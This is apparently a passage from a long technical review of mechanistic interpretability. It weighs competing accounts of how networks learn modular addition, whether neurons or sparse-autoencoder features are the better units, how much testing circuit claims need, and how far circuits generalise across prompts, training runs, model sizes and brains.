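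The formula gives a sufficient number of frequencies, but a network may learn more. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (the table of numbers that represents each input) learn every available frequency, which is 29 for $n = 59$. Adding an embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. So the logarithmic growth is a real regularity, but the theory doesn't fully explain it.

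Their theorem that neurons in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets is weaker than it sounds. It follows from the assumption that the neurons follow waves, and the definition of an approximate coset puts no useful limit on the number of steps, so all 59 numbers together count as one. The assumption has good support, since in many networks they could replace neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. In transformers with several layers, the later layers needed more complicated waves.

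For $n = 66$, networks preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66 and so give exact cosets, as we would expect if cosets are useful. But when $n$ was composite, networks often learned only one frequency that gives exact cosets, alongside others that give approximate ones. The exact theorem therefore inspires the account more than it describes what the networks do.

### Wrong, or true at a finer level

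McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which remains the same algorithm when programmers implement it with different data structures. If the comparison is right, the clock and the pizza could both be accurate descriptions at a finer level. McCracken and colleagues place their algorithm at Marr's computational level, but every network that adds correctly has the same description at that level. It seems more accurate to describe their algorithm as one with some steps left unspecified.

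*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, does conflict with the clock, concluding that it "does not occur naturally in practice". The researchers studied all the neurons with the same frequency as a group, looking at each neuron's input before the neuron sets negative values to zero. These inputs should form a circle, with one point for each answer, if attention had already added the angles, or a filled disc if the network had averaged.

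The shape depends on the neurons' preferred values. If each neuron prefers the same value for $a$ as for $b$, the group's activity depends on only two quantities:

$$\cos(wa)+\cos(wb), \qquad \sin(wa)+\sin(wb)$$

These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average. If the preferences are unrelated, the group needs four quantities and the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In a study of 703 trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found very similar preferences in transformers with fixed and ordinary attention. They also found a disc in both networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, including the supposed clock, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation.

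This is strong evidence that attention had not already added the angles in that network. But the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. They defined the pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores, not by the circuit that produces them. On their scale, 0 means that the right answer's score depends entirely on $a-b$, and 1 means that it doesn't depend on $a-b$ at all. Model A was at 0.17 and Model B at 0.85. Two networks can both have a disc before this step and still produce different scores, because later weights can partly compensate for the distance between $a$ and $b$.

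The dispute is easier to follow as a set of separate questions:

| Question | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network rely on a few frequencies? | The effect of removing frequencies | Yes, in Nanda and colleagues' network |
| Has attention already added the angles? | The neurons' inputs, as a circle or a disc | No, in the two released networks |
| Does the right answer's score depend on $a-b$? | The output scores | Strongly in Model A, much less in Model B |
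| Does the number of frequencies grow with $\log n$? | Networks trained with different $n$ | Yes with trainable embeddings, but not in every type of network |

The original clock account seems right about the frequencies and the approximate form of the output, but probably wrong about how some networks compute it. Whether Models A and B use "the same algorithm" depends on what we want to predict. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem predicts that accuracy will fall if we damage all but one frequency, but we need the finer description to predict whether pairs on opposite sides of the circle will fail first.

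Some apparent disagreements also come from measuring at different points. Nanda and colleagues measured neurons' outputs and described them with products of two waves, while McCracken and colleagues measured neurons' inputs and described them with sums of two waves. A neuron that sets negative values to zero can turn a sum of waves into an output that contains products, so both descriptions can fit the same neuron.

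The older labels are still in use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) builds on Nanda and colleagues' network and describes its mechanism as the clock. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) says the clock and the pizza provide "ground-truth baselines" for interpretability research. Using them as baselines is risky while their status is in dispute, because a method that correctly found a disc in a supposed clock would score poorly.

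### Changing the coordinates

In modular multiplication, the interpretation of undisputed data depends heavily on the choice of coordinates. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers on Modular Polynomials* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained to multiply used all frequencies about equally, while networks trained to add used only a few. The multiplication networks therefore appeared to use a different and much messier algorithm.

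Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the mess comes from listing the numbers in their usual order. For a prime modulus, we can write every number except 0 as a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are

$$3^0=1,\quad 3^1=3,\quad 3^2=2,\quad 3^3=6,\quad 3^4=4,\quad 3^5=5$$

To multiply 6 by 5 modulo 7, we can write them as powers of 3, $3^3$ and $3^5$, and add the exponents to get 8, which is 2 modulo 6. The answer is $3^2 = 9$, which is 2 modulo 7, the same remainder that 30 leaves. This turns multiplication into addition on a circle of six exponents. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by exponent, the network's frequencies became sparse again.

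The weights are the same in both cases, but the network appears to use every frequency when described in one set of coordinates and to implement a clock when described in the other. Failing to find a simple pattern in one set of coordinates is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But a researcher who tries enough sets of coordinates may find a simple pattern by chance, so it is important to test the pattern by intervening on it.

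Large language models complicate this further because they can take a longer route to the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B calculates with hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, a small network trained on months might go around a circle of 12. The study found that Llama first adds 8 + 6 = 14 in ordinary base 10, then converts the total to fit the 12-month cycle, giving 2, or February. The study located this information by intervening on subspaces, which are sets of directions in the model's activity, and identified 28 neurons that write to them. A diagram of the calculation could therefore show either its quantities, using the subspaces, or some of the parts that produce them, using the neurons.

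### Neurons or learned features

For most behaviours of language models, nobody knows the right coordinates in advance. Olah reported that many neurons, the obvious choice, respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) therefore argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing among other examples a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found clear examples of neurons with one meaning, but also of concepts spread over several neurons.

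The main alternative was to use the features that a sparse autoencoder learns, but these have turned out to be less stable than researchers hoped. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), an informal summary of the research, teams that mapped the same model reported different features. Features that seemed precise also became vaguer on closer inspection. For example, a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

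Suppose two units in a layer hold the inputs A and B, and later layers compute XOR. A sparse autoencoder with two features can recover A and B. One with three features can learn these instead:

$$\max(0, A-B), \qquad \max(0, B-A), \qquad \max(0, A+B-1)$$

The three features stand for "only A", "only B" and "both". Each set of features can reconstruct the layer's activity perfectly, but the set of three is sparser because at most one of its features is active at a time.

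With two features, the layer appears only to store the inputs, leaving all the computation to later layers. With three, the layer seems to have separated the cases already, so the output only needs to add "only A" to "only B", which is the two-case formula from the start of this report. But the autoencoder separated the cases, and the network may not do so anywhere. The result depends on how many features the researcher allowed. This is the same problem as an alignment map that does the computing, and it can arise even when the reconstruction is perfect.

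Neurons avoid this problem because every team that studies a model finds the same ones. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. In Cammarata's account, neurons extend their main meaning to related cases as they train. One language neuron responds first to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". The link looks arbitrary to anyone who sees only the first and last.

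A neuron pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two. In GPT-2 XL, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

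These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure the same thing, and Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Counting poles also makes it easier to find single meanings, because a neuron with one meaning on each side counts as two clean poles. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. Nanda also points out that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, since the neuron may do something different in combination with others.

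Anthropic has moved some way back towards neurons too. Its *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This does not mean that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different texts.

If most neurons have one main meaning, circuits made of neurons will be easier to read and easier for other teams to check. But modular addition shows that knowing each neuron's meaning isn't enough to identify the algorithm a network uses. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of 512 neurons each closely follow a single frequency, which is about as clear a meaning as a neuron can have. Yet a label such as "frequency 14" fits the clock, pizza and approximate Chinese remainder theorem algorithms equally well. To tell the clock from the pizza, researchers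 had to examine the shape formed by whole groups of neurons and the pattern of the output scores.

Researchers can also check whether a claim still holds when the units change. Nanda and colleagues tested the claim that their network relies on five frequencies this way. Replacing 433 neurons with single-frequency formulas barely changed the loss. They then kept only the ten directions that carry a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the loss halved. When they removed those ten directions and kept everything else, the network did worse than guessing. The three-feature account of XOR would fail a similar check, because neither of the layer's two units singles out any one of the three cases.

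## How far a circuit claim reaches beyond what was tested

Nanda and colleagues could run their addition network on all 12,769 possible inputs, which nobody can do with a language model. Researchers usually test a circuit on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts in one model. They then generalize from those prompts to the whole task, and sometimes from that model to language models in general or even to brains, though each of these generalizations can fail separately.

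### From a sample of prompts to all of them

He, Wu and colleagues turn claims such as "three attention heads are enough to carry the answer in the indirect-object task" into statements that a finite experiment can settle. Their interchange interventions replace the outputs of a set of heads $S$ at the last token with the same heads' outputs on a donor prompt that repeats the other name. An intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the donor's answer. The success rate $\mu_S$ is the share of successes over all prompt pairs the task can generate. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.9.

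An experiment can establish a claim only if $D^*$, the quantity introduced at the start of this report, is above zero. Its full definition is

$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the actual mechanism, $\theta'$ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that use experiment $a$. $P^a$ gives the probabilities of that experiment's possible results. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial provides for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. So $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against the hardest rival to exclude, with the best mix of experiments.

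When the claim is about one set of heads, each trial is a success or a failure, and the nearest rival is a model in which the set succeeds exactly as often as the threshold. The formula then reduces to

$$D^* = \mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

If the set succeeds 94% of the time and the threshold is 90%, $D^*$ is 0.0409 − 0.0307, or about 0.0102. With an error probability of 5%, the minimum average number of interventions, $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$, is then 293. He and colleagues tested this on a small recurrent network, with hidden units in place of heads. The table shows how this minimum changes as the best set's success rate approaches the 90% threshold.

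| Success rate of the best set | Minimum number of interventions | Median number used |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.5% | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Halving the gap requires roughly four times as much testing. The actual numbers are higher than the minimum partly because the experimenter didn't know in advance which of the 42 candidate sets would succeed.

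How much testing a claim needs also depends on its logical form. To show that some set of at most three heads is enough, a researcher needs to find only one, which He and colleagues call a witness. To show that no smaller set is enough, the researcher must exclude every single head and every pair. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs. Most are easy to exclude, because a pair that succeeded at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. Even so, excluding all the pairs took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions per model, compared with at most 2,560 for all the single heads.

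Researchers more commonly score the candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report the best. He and colleagues tested this method with the threshold set half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so any claim that a set met the threshold was false. The usual method accepted the false claim 38% of the time on 100 prompts and 16% of the time on 2,000. With hundreds of candidates, the best score is probably inflated by luck. Their own method accepted none of the false claims in 3,600 simulated audits. A half-point error in a success rate is harmless in itself, but it can change the reported circuit size from three heads to two.

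The researchers then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks: the indirect-object task, recalling capital cities, and multiple choice. Before each audit, they recorded the claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and the number fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. The three claims they did not certify all had a threshold of 98%, and the sets they tested most succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time.

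This is good evidence that researchers can generalize from a sample of prompts to a whole population, as long as they define the population. In the indirect-object audits, the population was every sentence that 12 templates can produce with a fixed list of names, places and objects, so the certificates don't apply to sentences from other templates.

### Why the certified circuits are so small

GPT-2 small needs only three heads by this criterion, all of them S-Inhibition Heads from Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. Replacing these three heads' outputs is enough to make the Name Movers copy the other name.

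The criterion excludes most of the remaining heads by design. He and colleagues change activity only at the last token, so the set cannot include the heads that detect the repeated name earlier in the sentence. The rest of the model also runs normally, so the three heads are enough to switch the answer in an intact model, but they could not produce it alone, which Wang and colleagues required of their circuit.

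A circuit's size is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the intervention that produced it. In GPT-2 small, three heads redirect the answer 90.5% of the time, which barely passes the threshold, while the best pair does so only 46.6% of the time. If the threshold were 95%, the circuit would need four heads, at least among the 14 most influential ones.

### Whether a new sample gives the same circuit

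A certificate applies to a set of heads that someone has already proposed. Many proposals come from automatic methods that score every connection in a model on a set of prompts and keep the connections with the highest scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether such methods find the same circuit again. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

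$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections each with this overlap would share about 72.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When the researchers calculated each connection's effect in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With a popular fast approximation, it was often larger than the average. The choice of settings mattered even more. In one version of Llama, changing them could reduce a circuit's overlap with the most typical circuit to 0.07. However, the circuits in that comparison had only 3 to 12 connections, and their outputs differed from the full model's on roughly 70% or more of prompts. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism behind the model's behaviour.

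Better methods can remove some of the instability. The standard method gradually changes one input into another and scores a connection by multiplying its total change in activity by the output's average sensitivity to it. Suppose a connection's activity rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the change, and the output's sensitivity to it is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The standard score is 0.5. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead multiply change by sensitivity at each step and add the results, which gives 0. With their method, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least about as much as with the standard method, and often more.

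They also explain why a circuit that works well on average can score terribly on individual prompts. The usual score divides how much the circuit's preference changes between two inputs by how much the full model's does. If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.03, the score is 3 instead of the ideal 1, even though the changes differ by only 0.02. They consider most of this variation in scores harmless.

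Circuits that vary with the choices made in finding them can still contain real information. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable choices such as the type of ablation, the performance measure and the prompts. The discovered circuits scored 0.27 on its measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

### Reworded prompts

In the experiments by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, with an average overlap of 0.80. The comparison is not quite fair, because they didn't reword the prompts for subject–verb agreement, one of the three tasks. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found the most striking differences on that task. They identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence's template. Circuits overlapped substantially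 within a group but shared almost no connections across groups. Since people can express a task in countless ways, Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers all of them.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a series of words, then sees the beginning of the series again and has to continue it. They used common words in some prompts and rare words in others, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found only in one group's circuit also helped with the other groups of words. In the four larger models, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

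Their tests might have missed real differences, so they also trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. The same tests detected that the models used different mechanisms for the two rules. This makes the copying result convincing, although the researchers changed the words and not the sentence structure. The copying result also means that the lack of overlap between Wu, Tonin and Cevher's two groups doesn't establish two mechanisms. Wu, Tonin and Cevher would need to test whether the circuits from one group still work on sentences from the other.

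In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied variants of four tasks in three models. For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit from one still reproduced the model's behaviour on the other.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which item is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
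| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

When the circuit from one variant works on another but not vice versa, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. The box task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The model has to name the first item in a list in one box variant and the eighth in another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first item scored 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on the eighth-item variant, where 1 means matching the full model. Some variants also change more than the wording, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object task. Still, the indirect-object results are a good reason to test a circuit on a new kind of sentence before claiming that it applies there.

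Using a wider mixture of prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit can perform well on varied prompts by combining several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with box prompts and searched for one circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, that circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But circuits found separately for each task scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task, so the two tasks use different mechanisms.

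### A guarantee of stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that small changes to the prompts will not change a circuit. Their method works with any procedure for finding circuits. It runs the procedure many times and, before each run, deletes each prompt with probability $p$. If a component appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, the method includes it. If the component is absent from more than that share, the method excludes it. Otherwise the method makes no decision. With high confidence, the decisions it does make stay the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where

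$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.95, $r$ is 5. A changed prompt can affect a run only if the method doesn't delete it. The chance that at least one of five changed prompts survives is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. The changes could therefore reduce a component's share of the runs from 95% to 54%, which is still a majority. With six changes it could fall to 48%.

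By the same calculation, the guarantee covers at most six changes when $p$ is 0.9, even for a component that appears in every run. Raising $p$ to 0.99 would let it cover up to 68, but each run would then use only about 1% of the prompts. Rewriting a whole dataset in a different style will soon exceed these limits.

The method's practical results are more impressive. On unusual images, such as pictures from a different source, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 small, they matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary circuits with up to 80% fewer connections. A certified circuit for recognising crocodiles kept a neuron for teeth but left out one for birds, which had probably been included because of a few of the photographs. Removing unstable parts therefore seems to remove some accidental ones. But the guarantee covers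 only stability, not correctness, because a discovery method that made the same mistake every time would also pass.

### Other training runs

Training starts from random weights, so repeating it produces a different network. When He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even, all 30 were 100% accurate. At a 90% threshold, ten networks needed two hidden units to carry the answer, 19 needed three and one needed four.

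The language-model comparison covers GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that Stanford researchers trained from different random starting points. GPT-2 small needs three heads, while each of the others needs two. This difference may not be due to chance alone, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately and the Stanford models scale their attention slightly differently. Comparing the Stanford models with one another is cleaner. Their best pairs of heads succeed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, so all five models need two heads at a threshold of 90%, but two need three at 95%.

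A model's measured circuit size can change during training without any obvious change in behaviour. In the second half of one Stanford model's training, the number of heads needed to reach 95% success went from two to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy stayed above 98%. The best pair's success rate crossed the 95% threshold but moved only between 93.7% and 96.3%. A difference of one head is therefore poor evidence that two models work differently.

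The heads' positions are more consistent than their labels. Each Stanford model's pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. The heads' numbers within those layers differ between models, but these numbers are arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found similar partial consistency in heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps regardless of the random starting point, but in the smallest model they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4.

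According to *Position* (2026), researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a model trained from a different random start, or at earlier stages of training. It may not, since the 50 fly models relied on different cells even though they had the same wiring and task.

### Larger models

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed the indirect-object circuit and another circuit through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost their roles, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same, which suggests that an algorithm can persist when the parts that carry it out change. In the same year, Merullo and colleagues compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the indirect-object task and a task about the colours of objects, and found that the two shared about 78% of their attention heads.

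Bayat Makou and colleagues point out weaknesses in both studies. Tigges and colleagues did not test whether the changes in heads affected what the circuits compute, and Merullo and colleagues extracted only one circuit for each task. Both studies also compared whole heads instead of particular connections. This is a lenient test because keeping a head usually means keeping all its outgoing connections, including many that the search did not select. In the copying task, these extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

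Newer experiments support part of the earlier conclusion. In Pythia models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found different-looking circuits that did the same job. But they compared circuits within each model, so they did not show that the small and large models use the same algorithm. Larger models may be harder to study. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that circuits in a one-billion-parameter Llama model varied more between samples than circuits in GPT-2 small.

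The number of heads in a circuit also doesn't show whether models of different sizes use the same algorithm. He et al. certified that Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters need exactly three, two and three heads respectively to carry the answer when recalling capital cities. All three models are at least 99.9% accurate. A model with two such heads could use the same intermediate variables as a model with three. Researchers could test whether an algorithm persists by specifying its variables in the smaller model, predicting the results of swapping them, and checking whether the same predictions hold in the larger one.

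Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across such changes and making the claim at that level. For example, sparse autoencoders may find different features in each training run, while the subspaces the features occupy remain similar. For the indirect-object task, there is better evidence for a common algorithm than for any particular list of heads, but that evidence comes mostly from a few families of fairly small models.

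### From a model to a brain

Researchers sometimes treat a circuit in a language model as a clue to how people process language. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to use ablation to compare language models with people. They used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They gave the same text to six language models and trained a simple statistical model to predict each person's brain activity from the language model's internal activity.

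Cui and colleagues then identified parameters that matter for all three languages and set the most important 1% of them to zero. This reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. When they removed parameters that matter mainly for one language, the predictions got worse mainly for native speakers of that language. They conclude that the results support a shared core with smaller specialisations for each language.

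The 60% fall is weak evidence about the brain, because the ablation almost destroyed the models' ability to process language. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Activity from a model this damaged would probably predict anything related to the text poorly.

The selective effects have another explanation. Removing the parameters for English makes the model's activity a worse description of English sentences. It should then predict English speakers' brain activity less well, even if English and Chinese speakers' brains process their own languages in exactly the same way. Each participant also heard only one language, so the experiment couldn't show whether one person's brain uses the same neurons for two languages.

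The experiment does establish which parameters the models need to predict the scans. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model provides only hypotheses about anything outside the model, since the model may use different computations from those that produced its training data. This applies to the physical world as well as to brains. A network trained on the positions of planets might predict them accurately by adding up circular motions, as ancient astronomers did, without representing gravity. The accurate retina model that pointed to the wrong type of cell shows the same risk in neuroscience.

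The hypothesis is useful only if it predicts something researchers can measure without the model. For example, if the brain has a shared core for language, temporarily disrupting it in bilingual people should impair their understanding of both languages by similar amounts. Disrupting an area specialised for one language should impair understanding of that language much more than the other.
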